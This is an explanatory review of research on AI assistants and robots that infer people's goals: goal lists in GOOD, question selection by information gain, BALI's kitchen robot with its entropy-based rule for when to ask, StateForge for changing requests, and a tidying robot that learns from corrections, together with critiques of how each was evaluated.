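An earlier version of the system used Bayes' rule directly. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to play a person with a particular goal, then calculated how likely that person was to say what the user had just said. For example, "I'd like something sweet" is more likely from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles.

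They also included an "Unspecified Goal", in which the language model played a person without being given a goal. This is close to the "not decided yet" hypothesis in the breakfast example, except that the model supplies the likelihoods, so nobody has to estimate them. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", the Unspecified Goal explains the request better than cocoa or noodles would. The assistant then proposes new goals and takes no action if the Unspecified Goal is still the most likely.

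However, like the safeguards for the robot arms, the Unspecified Goal doesn't distinguish someone who wants a drink that isn't on the list, such as lemonade, from someone who has no drink in mind. Adding lemonade helps the first person but not the second, who never sees the list. Both versions of the system have the model ask the user a question, and the later version's prompt calls for an open-ended one. Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that offering concrete options would work better for someone who can't yet say what she wants, and GOOD could show her options it has already generated.

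The assistant could also choose its questions more systematically. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has a language model choose the question with the highest expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty. If eight cakes are equally likely, a yes-or-no question that splits them four and four gains one bit, while a question about just one of them gains about 0.54 bits. This approach did substantially better than simply prompting a model for questions, both in games of Twenty Questions and in tests of inferring users' preferences. But it also relies on the person having an answer.

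### Ranking goals is easier than proposing them

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD's ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions, treating the answers as goals. In one version, a language model rephrased each of the five options four times, so the 20 candidates always included the correct answer. In the other, the model generated ten candidates itself, and the correct answer might not be among them. The table gives averages over three runs, with ranges where the researchers tried two models.

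| Method | Correct answer among the candidates | Candidates generated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 100% | 33% |
| Asking for the most likely goal | 59–63% | 32–34% |
| Asking for a probability for each goal | 56–61% | 27–33% |
| Answering from the full question | – | 37% |
| Answering from a summary | – | 33% |

Pairwise comparison was perfect when the correct answer was among the candidates. When the correct answer might be missing, pairwise comparison got 10 of 30 questions right (33%), no better than the 11 from answering directly from the full question. The most natural explanation is that the model usually failed to propose the right answer, which no ranking method could then choose. Proposing the right goal is therefore the bottleneck, at least on this test.

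The test only roughly indicates how a model would do in conversations with people, because each question has one correct answer and the model can't ask anyone to clarify it. The equivalent test of the earlier version was even easier. It measured how well a model could match the correct answer to a paraphrase of it, and a small Llama model did this 94.4% of the time. Adding the Unspecified Goal to the candidates lowered the figure only to 93.2%.

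The same division appears in research on how people guess each other's goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out that computational models usually assumed a small fixed list of goals and so did not explain how people come up with plausible goals. They asked 100 people to watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess which word the person was spelling. The available blocks could spell about 150 to 800 words.

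The model proposes words that would complete what is already there, then checks whether a sensible person aiming for each word would have made the moves seen so far. If the blocks read "ink", the model might propose "pink". If the person then puts T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would have moved the P onto the stack. This model matched people's guesses better than models that proposed words without checking them or calculated a probability for every possible word. The match was closest when the model kept only two guesses at a time.

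When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model weighs a new guess, it also divides by the probability of having proposed it, so a word doesn't gain weight just for being an obvious suggestion. GOOD doesn't make this correction, and it uses language models both to propose goals and to compare them, so a typical cake may have an advantage at both stages over the unusual one she wants.

### Groceries, a simulated home and computer code

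Ma and colleagues then tested the whole system. In the grocery test, the assistant searched a supermarket's inventory and filled a basket. In the household test, a robot in the simulated home AI2-THOR made breakfast or arranged a room by picking up, moving, slicing and cooking things. In one coding test, the assistant wrote Python programs from scratch, and in another it fixed problems in existing software.

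A language model played the user, following a written profile, and was told not to reveal its preferences too quickly. The researchers compared two versions of GOOD with two assistants that kept no list of goals. One assistant read the whole conversation before acting, and the other read only a summary. The simpler version of GOOD skipped the pairwise comparisons and asked the model which set was most likely.

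In each of the four tests, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat both baselines on task performance, as scored by another language model. This is a fairly lenient standard, because only one of GOOD's two versions had to succeed in each test. GOOD also used slightly more computation per round, since proposing and ranking goals takes extra calls to the model. Comparing every pair among ten candidate sets, for example, takes 45 comparisons. The advantage was larger for the robot and for coding than for groceries, where many different baskets would be acceptable.

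To check the automated judge, Ma and colleagues also had people rate some of the results, with these average scores:

| Test | Method | People | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Full conversation, no goal list | 65% | 76% |
| Groceries | GOOD, pairwise comparison | 75% | 82% |
| Groceries | GOOD, simple prompt | 77% | 84% |
| Robot | Full conversation, no goal list | 44% | 29% |
| Robot | GOOD, pairwise comparison | 63% | 76% |
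| Robot | GOOD, simple prompt | 62% | 48% |

The human ratings are the best evidence that the list helps, with gains of about 10 points for groceries and almost 20 for the robot. The case for the pairwise comparisons is weaker. Ranking with them did very well on the multiple-choice test but made little difference to the human ratings, which were almost equal for the two versions of GOOD.

Ma and colleagues report correlations between people's scores and the judge's of 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot. But each correlation comes from only three pairs of averages, one for each method, so even a high correlation is weak evidence that the judge can score an individual basket or breakfast. For the robot, the judge's scores for the two versions of GOOD differed by 28 points, while people's scores differed by less than two.

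The list may also help less when the underlying model is stronger. In the robot test with GPT-4.1-mini, the pairwise version scored about 13 points higher than the full-conversation baseline on conversation quality. With o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, the difference was about 5 points. In the grocery test with o4-mini, the pairwise version scored slightly below the baseline, although the simple-prompt version scored about 8 points above it.

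In the earlier version, Ma and colleagues found that human ratings showed no significant improvement over an assistant without goals in either the grocery or the robot test, though an automated judge's ratings did for groceries. The system, the profiles and the scoring all changed between the two versions, so it isn't clear which change produced the later gains.

### Whether the list explains the actions

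An explicit list of goals should make it easier to see why the assistant did something. If it buys almond flour for someone with a nut allergy, an engineer can check whether "no nuts" was missing from the list or the assistant ignored it. Ma and colleagues tried to measure this with an interpretability score, for which an automated judge rated how clearly the assistant's goals in each round explained its actions. GOOD scored much higher than the baselines.

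Part of this gap comes from how the score was defined. The judge had to count a lack of visible goal reasoning as a failure, and the baselines showed none. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the large gap is "expected by design". The score therefore can't show that GOOD's actions are easier to understand than those of, for example, an assistant that explains each purchase in a sentence.

It also doesn't show that the list *caused* the actions. The model that chooses actions also reads the conversation, so it might leave out the butter because the woman said "no dairy", whatever the list contains. AssistanceZero raised a similar problem, since the trained policy could act without using its goal grid. A direct test would be to delete "no dairy" from GOOD's list, leave the conversation unchanged, and see whether butter appears in the basket. Ma and colleagues suggest related future work in which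 people correct the goals themselves.

### Changes of mind that can be scored

More recently, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested changing requests on problems with known answers. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, they turned each problem into a conversation in which a simulated user gradually revealed details, revised some of them, and switched from one task to another. After six changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Even capable models, then, have trouble working out from the conversation alone what the user currently wants.

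In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explicit list of goals helps. They represent a request as a set of goals in words, much as Ma and colleagues do, and their simulated user adds, deletes and replaces goals during the conversation. Their system, StateForge, works out which requirements still apply before another model attempts the task. The table gives average scores out of 1 on 125 tasks, including coding, mathematics and database queries.

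| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation with changes of mind | 0.367 |
| Conversation managed with a running summary | 0.354 |
| Conversation plus StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Conversation plus the true list | 0.549 |
| Final request in a single message | 0.778 |

The explicit list helped, but the running summary didn't. A summary can keep both "use butter" and "no dairy" without settling which one still applies. StateForge also removes conclusions that depended on a withdrawn goal. In the cake example, it would drop the plan for buttercream icing as well as the butter.

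But the list recovered only about a quarter of the lost performance, and even a perfect list recovered less than half. The score was 0.734 in equally long conversations without any revisions, so length alone wasn't the main problem. Even when the model was given the perfect list, the old requests were still in the conversation and may have continued to influence its answer. GOOD's action prompt also includes the old conversation alongside the current goals, so it could have the same weakness.

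These experiments come closer to Wednesday's change of mind than the Minecraft study did, but every conversation ends with a goal chosen in advance. Tack and colleagues start with the original problem and work backwards, inventing earlier requests that the user can later revise. This gives them a correct answer to score against, but the assistant can't affect the user's final goal.

### Profiles written before the conversation

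GOOD's experiments have the same limitation. Ma and colleagues designed the open-universe game partly around the idea that people construct preferences as they go, but each simulated user follows a profile that doesn't change. One of them, Zoe, is allergic to nuts and likes lemon drizzle cake. The judge's scoring guide for her basket lists eight essential ingredients, including flour, eggs and lemons, as well as forbidden ones. The researchers wrote down her goal in advance and hid it from the assistant.

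Another profile describes someone who chooses food by tarot readings, guided by mood and intuition. This shopper might well start without a clear goal, but the scoring guide still lists what should be in the basket, including root vegetables, whole grains, leafy greens and honey. The assistant would lose marks if the conversation led the shopper to happily choose a frozen pizza instead.

The scoring can also miss serious mistakes. Essential ingredients count for 40% of the grocery score, useful additions for 20%, extras for 10% and the absence of forbidden items for 30%. One forbidden item reduces that last part from 10 points to 3. If Zoe's basket had all eight essentials, a useful addition, an extra and a packet of almonds, it would score

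0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9

which rounds to 8 out of 10, despite her allergy.

GOOD's list is not guaranteed to converge on what a person wants, however long the conversation. The model may never propose the right goal, or may remove it too early. If the conversation becomes longer than the model can read at once, GOOD clears the whole list and has to rebuild it.

GOOD also works only with text. Even in the simulated home, the robot receives the names of objects instead of seeing them, and it learns about the user only from what she says. Someone making breakfast may say very little while her actions reveal a good deal about what she wants. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), which uses GOOD as a baseline for a cooking robot, notes that GOOD neither considers the person's past actions when choosing what to do nor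 anticipates what she might do next.

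## A kitchen robot that combines vague requests, observed actions and questions

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Debasmita Ghose and colleagues at Yale present a method for a cooking robot called Bidirectional Action–Language Inference (BALI). The robot uses a person's actions to interpret her vague request, and the request to interpret her actions. Asking for a sweet, healthy breakfast could fit several dishes, as could taking out oats and fruit, but together they suggest fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait. Like GOOD, BALI uses a language model to update a list of possible goals, so nobody has to specify the dishes beforehand.

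### One dinner, step by step

In the paper's main illustration, a person and a robot arm take turns. The person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil. The water could be for pasta or rice, but the robot considers pasta more likely and fetches some. She adds it to the pot, which makes a pasta dish more likely. The kitchen has ingredients for several, so the robot asks, "Do you want red or white sauce?" She says red, so it fetches a tomato. She blends the tomato into a sauce, and the robot serves the dish.

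Throughout the meal, the robot keeps a one-sentence summary of the likely dish, the cooking stage, the ingredients in use and sensible next steps. Once the pasta is in the pot, the summary might be "Making a quick Italian pasta dish; the pasta is cooking and needs a sauce." This keeps the robot from changing its guess about the dish too readily after a single ambiguous action. If she then takes out a lemon, the robot can treat it as an ingredient for the pasta instead of switching to lemonade.

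A language model uses this summary, her preferences and her actions so far to propose dishes she might be making. It adds dishes as evidence for them appears and drops those that no longer fit. A language model also scores how well each dish matches what she has said and done.

### Scoring an action against several dishes

BALI doesn't simply pick the likeliest dish and work towards it. A language model judges how relevant each possible action is to every dish on the list and to every preference she has stated. Ghose and colleagues call each set of scores an *attractor field*, a term from motion planning, where a destination "pulls" a robot towards it. The total score of an action a is

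S(a) = Σ w_g F_g(a) + Σ w_l F_l(a)

Here F_g(a) is the action's relevance to dish g, F_l(a) is its relevance to preference l, and the weights w set how much each one counts. The first sum covers all dishes and the second covers all preferences.

Suppose the person has just put water on to boil, and the list contains two pasta dishes and a risotto. If every weight is 1, the scores might be as follows.

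| Action | Tomato pasta | Cream pasta | Tomato risotto | "Quick" | "Italian" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch pasta | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| Fetch a tomato | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Fetch cream | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Fetch rice | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Fetching pasta scores highest because two of the dishes need it. Suppose the robot gives the risotto a probability of 0.4 and each pasta dish 0.3. A robot that worked towards the most likely dish would fetch rice, even though there is a 60% chance that she is making pasta. With the scores above, BALI would still fetch the pasta, and would probably bring the right ingredient without knowing which dish she is making. Javdani and colleagues' feeding robot used a similar idea when it moved the fork closer to all three bites at once.

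One drawback is that relevance scores can't be negative. If she says "no dairy", cream can score 0 for that preference, but this doesn't cancel the 5 points it gets from the cream pasta. So the language model has to take the cream pasta off the list, or rule out fetching cream before the scoring starts.

The robot also looks a few moves ahead. A language model filters the valid actions, keeping those that fit the current dishes and preferences. The robot then imagines how the person might respond to each one, what it could do after that, and so on up to a fixed number of moves. Each sequence has a cost:

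C(a₁, …, a_H) = −Σ S(a_t)

The sum covers every move in the sequence, including the person's. The robot takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest sum, waits for the person to act, and then plans again. It can therefore choose an action with a modest score if that action makes better ones possible, such as collecting the water needed to cook the pasta.

### When a question is worth the interruption

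BALI asks a question when it is uncertain enough about the dish to justify interrupting. It measures this uncertainty by the *entropy* of its belief:

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

Here p(g) is the probability of dish g and log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 when the robot is certain of one dish. It reaches its maximum, log n, when all n dishes on the list are equally likely. The robot asks if

H > C_q log n

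where C_q is the cost of interrupting.

If four dishes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28, compared with a maximum of log 4 = 1.39. The ratio is 0.92, so the robot asks a question when the cost of asking is below 0.92. If one dish had a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy would be 0.59, and the robot would ask only at a cost below 0.42. At a cost of 1 or more it never asks, because the entropy for n dishes can't exceed log n.

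The cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily, to discourage the robot from asking several in quick succession:

C_q = C_max − (C_max − C_min) Δt / T

Here Δt is the time since the last question. Once Δt reaches T, the cost stays at C_min. Suppose the cost starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 per turn to a minimum of 0.5. With the first set of probabilities, the robot could ask again after one turn, when the cost is 0.9, but with the second set it would not ask again at all.

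Multiplying the cost by log n makes the rule depend on how evenly the robot's belief is spread over the list. As a result, adding unlikely dishes to the list can make the robot less willing to ask, even though it is hardly any surer of what she wants. A robot that considers two dishes equally likely has the maximum entropy and asks at any cost below 1. If the language model adds two far-fetched dishes with a probability of 0.01 each, leaving 0.49 for each of the original two, the robot asks only at a cost below 0.57.

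### What an interruption costs

The interruption cost represents a question's effect on people, and experiments suggest that this effect depends on what they notice and prefer. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, had 30 people memorise ten words while walking to a workstation, where they wrote the words down with a pen that a robot brought. When the robot asked them on the way where they were going, the question hardly affected how many words they remembered, but they rated the robot significantly less helpful than when it asked nothing. However, a hidden operator made sure that the robot brought the right pen whatever they answered, so their answers never improved its help. People might mind a question less if they could see that it prevented a mistake.

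Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *EgoAsk* that people responded more favourably to questions about their belongings, such as where a particular cup is kept. Some of the 18 participants said that questions interrupted their tidying, but 11 preferred being asked during the task to answering questions afterwards or deciding what to teach the robot. Others wanted to finish tidying first. A single penalty for asking questions would therefore suit some people better than others.

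The idea of a penalty that falls with time came from *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020). In that study, a robot poured juice while a person made sandwiches in the same small space. The study compared three versions of the robot with 15 people: one that was silent, one that followed hand-written rules, and one that weighed the penalty for each message against the message's likely effect on the task. One hand-written rule was to ask where the person was going if no destination had a probability of at least 0.35.

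The team's average score, which penalised slow work and collisions, was −292 with the silent robot, −312 with the robot that followed hand-written rules and −236 with the robot that weighed benefits against drawbacks. The robot that weighed benefits against drawbacks spoke more often than the rule-following one, 5.4 times per task compared with 4.4, so its better score didn't come from interrupting less. The hand-written rules also covered announcements and commands, so the experiment doesn't show how well a threshold for questions would work alone.

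BALI's rule is partway between these two approaches. It accounts for the cost of interrupting but uses entropy as a stand-in for the benefit of an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that this ignores whether the answer would change what the assistant does. Suppose the robot considers fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait equally likely, and its best next action is to cut the fruit either way. Entropy is at its maximum, so BALI would ask at any cost below 1. But the answer wouldn't change the next action, so the robot could cut the fruit before asking.

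Their alternative compares the reward expected from acting now with the reward expected from asking first and acting on the answer, minus a penalty for the exchange. They tested this against a rule much like BALI's, which keeps asking until the entropy falls below a fixed fraction of its maximum. In tests on ambiguous written questions with GPT-5.4-mini, the entropy rule and a related one came close to their system in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

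Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that their system asked fewer clarifying questions when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, because a correction also provides information. Likewise, if a kitchen robot fetches the wrong jar, the person can send it back, but nobody can take cream out of the sauce once the robot has poured it in. A robot could therefore guess which jar to fetch but ask before pouring, whereas BALI's rule treats both actions alike. Another option is to train a system to decide when to ask, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *PACT*.

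### Choosing the question

Once BALI decides to ask, it considers questions about food preferences, ingredients and appliances, and imagines the possible answers to each. It then scores each question by expected information gain, the measure that Choudhury and colleagues used, which here is the average fall in entropy:

ΔH = H − Σ p(ans) H(g | ans)

Here p(ans) is the probability of an answer, and H(g | ans) is the entropy that would remain after it. The robot uses relevance scores again to calculate the remaining entropy. For example, "warm" is highly relevant to oatmeal and hardly relevant to a parfait, so that answer would shift probability towards oatmeal.

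For simplicity, Ghose and colleagues treat all answers to a question as equally likely, which can make the robot ask the wrong question. Suppose the four probabilities above are for pasta with tomato sauce (0.4), with cream sauce (0.3), with tomato sauce and olives (0.2), and with cream sauce and mushrooms (0.1). The table compares two questions, assuming that each answer rules out the dishes that don't match it and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

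| Question | Entropy reduction, using the real chance of each answer | Entropy reduction, treating answers as equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Red or white sauce? | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Do you want mushrooms? | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The sauce question is about twice as informative as the mushroom question, because the answer about mushrooms will probably be "no". But a "yes" would identify the dish completely, and the simplification gives both answers equal weight, so the robot would ask about mushrooms. It could avoid this by calculating the probability of each answer from its own belief, which gives "yes" only 0.1.

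The robot then adds the person's answer to her stated preferences and uses it in the summary, the next round of proposed dishes and the scoring of actions. An answer of "red" can therefore raise the score of fetching a tomato before the robot has settled on a dish.

### Fewer mistakes without a better guess

Ghose and colleagues tested BALI mainly with a simulated person. They started with 30 recipes for pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies and parfaits, and 50 preferences such as "savory" and "breakfast". They decided by hand which preferences applied to each recipe, which gave 967 pairs of preferences that shared at least one recipe. For each pair, they randomly chose one of the shared recipes for the simulated person to cook.

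The robot received the two preferences but had no list of recipes. A recipe took about 23 steps on average. The simulated person never made a mistake, so every extra step was attributed to the robot.

The researchers compared BALI with three alternatives. The first asked a language model for the next action. The second ignored the stated preferences and searched for sequences of future actions to which a language model assigned a high probability, given the steps so far. The third was the earlier, Bayesian version of GOOD, which chose an action to suit the goal it rated most likely. Accuracy in the table is the share of steps at which the robot guessed correctly.

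| Method | Mistakes per meal | Best guess correct | Correct dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only, small | 13.1 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Language model only, large | 11.4 | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

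Without questions, BALI made 64% fewer mistakes than GOOD, but its best guess was right only 0.8 percentage points more often. Asking an average of about two questions per meal raised the small model's accuracy by almost 18 percentage points but prevented less than one further mistake. BALI's planning therefore removed most of the mistakes, while the questions mainly helped it identify the dish.

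A robot can be useful well before it identifies the goal. If the person might want either tomato pasta or cream pasta, the robot can collect water and fetch the pasta before it knows which. BALI's top three guesses included the correct dish 98% of the time, and it chose actions that suited all of those guesses. GOOD's top three included the correct dish about 90% of the time, but it acted only on its first guess.

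Results from the two language-model baselines also suggest that identifying the dish and helping to make it are partly separate skills. The larger model guessed the dish correctly less often than the smaller one (45% vs. 56%) but made fewer mistakes.

It is less clear which part of BALI's planning caused the improvement. Looking ahead was probably not enough by itself, since the actions-only method looked ahead too and made 11.8 mistakes. That method also ignored the person's preferences and scored actions differently from BALI. Ghose and colleagues didn't test BALI without look-ahead, so the improvement may come largely from scoring each action against all the plausible dishes and preferences.

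The comparison is also somewhat unfair to GOOD, which was designed for conversations. BALI's 4.9 mistakes are still a considerable burden, since they add more than a fifth to the length of an average recipe. With questions and the larger model, the extra steps still came to about 14%.

### When the robot knows the recipes

In a second set of simulations, the robot had the list of 30 recipes. One version of BALI also had known ways to make each one, such as pouring the oats before or after the milk. The researchers trained a classifier on 300,000 action sequences, 10,000 per recipe, to predict the dish from the steps so far. They also replaced the language model's relevance scores with scores based on how often each action appears in the known methods.

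| Method, with the recipes known | Mistakes per meal | Best guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 5.0 | 49.1% |
| BALI, no questions | 1.9 | 62.5% |
| BALI with questions | 1.6 | 64.0% |
| BALI with known methods, no questions | 0.1 | 68.4% |
| BALI with known methods and questions | 0 | 95.0% |

Knowing the recipes cut mistakes by more than half for both GOOD and BALI. Yet the accuracy of GOOD's guesses fell from 56.7% to 49.1%, which is further evidence that better help doesn't require better guesses. When the recipes were known, BALI made almost no mistakes, even though its best guess was wrong nearly a third of the time.

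Questions added only 1.5 points of accuracy when the robot had the list of recipes but not the known methods, and almost 27 when it had both. This may be because the robot can use an answer such as "warm" only if it can tell which recipes fit, and the known methods helped it link preferences to recipes more reliably. But that doesn't explain why questions also helped so much when the robot had neither the list nor the methods. Ghose and colleagues don't explain the difference.

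The actions-only method in these simulations, which also used known ways to make the recipes, made 2.1 mistakes per meal without using anything the person said. It looks for *critical decision points*, situations where people with different goals would do different things next. The same group's *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* defines these by comparing the likely next actions for every pair of goals and adding up the differences. The robot then tries to bring the person to such a point. If it has already fetched the pasta and boiled the water, the person's next step may be to choose a sauce, and the robot learns as much from that choice as it would from an answer to a question.

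Nothing comparable leads BALI's planner to make the person's next move informative. It adds up the scores of her actions and the robot's, so it favours sequences in which she also does something that suits many dishes. An earlier cooking robot from the group, in *I've Changed My Mind*, counts only its own actions in order to make hers more informative. It does the broadly useful jobs itself, and since these don't need repeating, the person is left with the steps that distinguish one dish from another.

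### Three meals with a real robot

Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a real robot arm, but only in three trials, with members of their research group who had not worked on the project. For safety, they used mock ingredients, such as coloured beads for liquids, and appliances without heat or blades. Participants said each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognise it on camera.

One participant asked for "something quick" and started on a smoothie. The robot correctly predicted a fruit-based recipe, but it began blending when it should have kept fetching ingredients. Another asked for "something healthy" and started a vegetable salad. Since the vegetables suited several dishes, the robot asked whether the participant would use the pan or the bowl. The participant chose the bowl, and the robot then mostly helped with the salad, although the participant marked one step, pouring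 oil into the bowl, as a mistake.

The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, even though it used the small model and looked only two moves ahead. If it did this on half the steps of an average recipe, the person would wait about two and a half minutes in total, which would matter most for a quick meal. The researchers suggest reducing the delay by considering fewer actions, storing scores for reuse or using smaller models.

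### A recipe fixed from the first step

The simulated person had a recipe before the first step and followed it to the end, so she had a definite goal even though her request was vague. A person who asked for something sweet for breakfast might be happy with either oatmeal or a parfait, but the simulation would count fetching yoghurt as a mistake if the recipe was oatmeal. The mistake counts may therefore be too high for a person who would have accepted several dishes.

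The real participants named their dish only at the end, when they also marked the robot's mistakes. They could have settled on a dish while cooking, but the trials didn't record when each participant decided. They could also have marked an early step as a mistake because it didn't fit the dish they eventually chose, even if it was reasonable at the time.

Some of BALI's questions, such as "Red or white sauce?", could help an undecided person because they offer the kind of concrete options that helped in Kim and colleagues' experiments. A question about the pan or the bowl might not help, because the person would need to know the dish to answer it. BALI does not account for this difference, since it measures only how much an answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty.

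With the entropy rule, the robot can also fail to detect that she is undecided. If it becomes confident in a dish she never intended to make, as in the breakfast example, it will stop asking questions when a suggestion would be most useful.

Ghose and colleagues also leave changes of mind to future work. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* handles them by checking whether the person's past actions could all belong to one recipe. Suppose she fetches yoghurt, chops lettuce and then takes out chocolate. No recipe on the robot's list uses all three, so it infers that she has switched recipes. It drops past actions one at a time, starting with those that fit the fewest recipes, until the rest could belong to one recipe. Here it might ignore the chopping of the lettuce but still count the yoghurt, which she could use in a parfait.

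That robot needs the full list of recipes and doesn't use speech, so adding the same check to BALI would not be straightforward. BALI's language model can still stop considering a dish when the person's actions no longer support it. But the one-sentence summary might delay this, because it makes the robot more likely to discount a single action that doesn't fit, and that action may be the first sign that the person has changed their mind.

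## A tidying assistant that learns from corrections when preferences change

A person who changes her mind without saying so may still undo what the robot has done. If she used to keep mugs on the bottom shelf and now wants them on top, she can move a mug the robot has just put on the bottom. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated tidying assistant that learns from such corrections, using a method called BLR-HAC ("bootstrapped logistic regression for human-agent collaboration"). Later work has collected corrections from real people and tried other ways to keep up with changing preferences.

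### A table of weights instead of a finished shelf

In each round, a simulated person picks an object, such as a mug, and the robot puts it somewhere on the shelf. If she wants it elsewhere, she moves it there. Each place holds only one object, and they continue until every object has a place.

The robot uses a table of weights rather than a picture of the finished shelf. The table has a row for each object and a column for each place, and each weight is a number for how well that object suits that place. When the person picks the mug, the robot chooses the place with the highest weight in the mug's row.

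The table lies between an explicit estimate of the person's goal and no estimate at all. An engineer can read it, and the robot consults it before every placement, as BALI consults its list of dishes. But the table describes the person's preferences without specifying an end state as her goal. Suppose a mug and a bowl both have their highest weight for the top shelf, which has room for one of them. Whichever she picks first goes there, so the same table can lead to two different finished shelves.

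The table also differs from a belief because it holds a single estimate of her preferences instead of probabilities for several. A high weight could come from her corrections or from a guess about people in general, and the robot can't distinguish the two, so it has no basis for deciding when to ask her.

### A good first guess, then small corrections

A robot that started with an empty table would misplace most objects at first. In the first stage, Newman and colleagues therefore trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in modern language models, to supply the table's starting weights. They trained it on 1,000 simulated users whose preferences clustered around four types. The transformer reads up to 50 earlier steps with a user and outputs a complete table. They trained it to produce tables that would have put each object where the user wanted it.

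The results below are for new simulated users, before the robot adjusts any weights. For comparison, the second column gives the expected accuracy of choosing an empty place at random, which rises as the shelf fills up. The transformer in the third column predicted places without first producing a table.

| Objects and places | Random empty place | Transformer, no table | Transformer with table |
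|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 73% | 77% |
| 10 | 29% | 60% | 67% |
| 25 | 15% | 16% | 41% |

With 25 objects, the transformer was hardly better than chance until it had to output its prediction as a table. However, the simulated users also chose places using a table of weights, so the robot's model had the same form as the preferences it was learning. The table might help less with a real person whose choices don't follow one.

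In the second stage, the robot adjusts the table after each correction. It lowers the weight of the place it chose and raises the weight of the place the person chose, both by the same amount α:

w(object, robot's place) ← w(object, robot's place) − α

w(object, person's place) ← w(object, person's place) + α

Suppose α is 0.3 and the robot puts the mug on the top shelf, where its weight is highest. The person moves it to the bottom.

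| | Top, before | Bottom, before | Top, after | Bottom, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The robot will now put the mug on the bottom shelf. The bowl's weights stay the same, because she hasn't corrected the bowl.

If the robot chooses the right place, the two changes apply to the same cell and cancel out, so accepted placements don't make the robot more confident. If the person accepts the mug on the bottom shelf for a month and then wants it on top again, a single correction restores the original weights and the robot switches back. A robot that treated every accepted placement as further evidence could take much longer to switch. The drawback is that an accidental correction counts as much as a deliberate one. If the person moves the mug only because she needs the top shelf for a vase, the robot treats that as her preference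 for mugs.

Each update takes two operations for every pairing of an object with a place, or 1,250 in the largest setting, compared with about 400 million to retrain the transformer. Newman and colleagues wanted to avoid making people wait while the robot learned. Either way the wait would be short, since an ordinary modern processor can do 400 million operations in well under a second. The difference would matter more if the starting table came from a much larger model.

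### What happened when the preference changed

When the simulated user's preference stayed the same for 20 episodes, each a complete round of tidying, BLR-HAC did about as well as a transformer that kept retraining. Both performed much better at first than a robot that learned from scratch, and in the largest setting that robot never caught up.

In another test, Newman and colleagues changed the user's preference after ten episodes without telling the robot. All three methods became less accurate, but BLR-HAC's accuracy fell least in every setting. It then kept pace with the transformer with five or ten objects. With 25 objects, the transformer recovered faster, and BLR-HAC improved only about as quickly as the robot that had started from scratch. Newman and colleagues call this "mixed support" for their expectation that BLR-HAC would recover well.

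The paper doesn't explain why BLR-HAC's performance fell least. Part of its advantage over the transformer may be that it can use a correction immediately, so it could begin to recover during the first episode after the change, while the transformer retrained only between episodes.

Its slower recovery with 25 objects is easier to understand. The update is fast because it changes only two cells, but for the same reason, a correction to the mug has no effect on the glasses. If the person has moved all her drinking vessels to the top shelf, she has to correct them one by one. A transformer has more capacity to learn that such objects usually go together, so retraining it on one correction can change its predictions for others. Newman and colleagues suggest that the transformer makes better use of the extra data each episode provides in the largest setting.

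A table can share information between objects if its rows stand for qualities, such as "glass" or "mug-shaped", instead of individual objects. Newman's thesis compared the two kinds of table with simulated users. When a user placed objects largely by their qualities, the assistant learned slightly faster with the shared table and could place new objects. It did better with a separate row for each object when the user's placements had little to do with those qualities. A row for "glass" can't record, for example, that someone keeps one favourite glass apart from the others.

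*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes describing household arrangements by four broader qualities: how practical a place is, whether it suits the person's habits, whether similar things are together, and whether the placement makes common sense. Because there are only four, a few corrections could affect predictions for a whole kitchen, provided the qualities capture what the person cares about.

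### The case for learning during the task

Designers often learn people's preferences by showing them imagined outcomes and asking which they would choose. Newman argues that household robots should instead learn from what people naturally do during a chore. Collecting answers in advance is a burden, and someone's choice for an imagined kitchen may not match what she wants in her own. Answers collected in advance also miss preferences that change during the chore.

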